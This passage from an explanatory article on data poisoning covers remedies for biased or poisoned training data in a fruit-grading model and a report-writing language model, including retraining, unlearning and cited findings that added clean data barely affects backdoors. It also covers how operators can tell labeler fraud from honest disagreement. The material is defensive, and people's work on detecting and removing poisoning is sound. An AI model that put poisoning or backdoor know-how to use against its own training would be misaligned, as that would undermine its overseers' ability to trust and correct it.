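The grading model is small, so the company should retrain it without the biased grades or with another labeler's grades instead. For the language model that writes quality reports, the company can return to the version it bought and repeat the fine-tuning on clean documents. Unlearning makes sense mainly as a stopgap or when retraining is too expensive. Adding clean data is a weaker remedy. The NSA guidance suggests outnumbering poisoned examples if there are few of them, but Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference to backdoors. After any of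 these remedies, the company should test the new model on the ground-truth items that the old one got wrong.

### Misconduct or honest disagreement

An audit can show that a labeler is biased, and by how much, but not why. With the russet pears, it would flag the 45 labelers who reject sound fruit, and they need training rather than punishment. When labelers choose between two well-written reports, there may be no correct answer, and a labeler whose taste differs from the operator's hasn't done anything wrong.

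The operator needs other evidence to judge whether the bias is intentional. A bias is more suspicious if it favours one grower, disappears on items that the labeler could recognise as checks, or began at the same time as a particular contract. A bias that affects all growers' fruit equally looks more like the result of a bad screen or a misread manual. The operator can ask the labeler to explain their labels for some of the disputed photographs, choosing ones it won't use as checks again. An honest labeler may point out a mistake in the ground truth.

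The response should match what the operator knows. A confirmed bias justifies correcting someone's grades, reducing their weight and offering training, whatever its cause. Dismissal or an accusation of fraud needs separate evidence, such as a payment from a grower or answers copied from another account. A company that audited monthly and dismissed people on a single flag at the 1% level would lose about six honest labelers a year and have to replace them with newcomers whose records it doesn't yet know.
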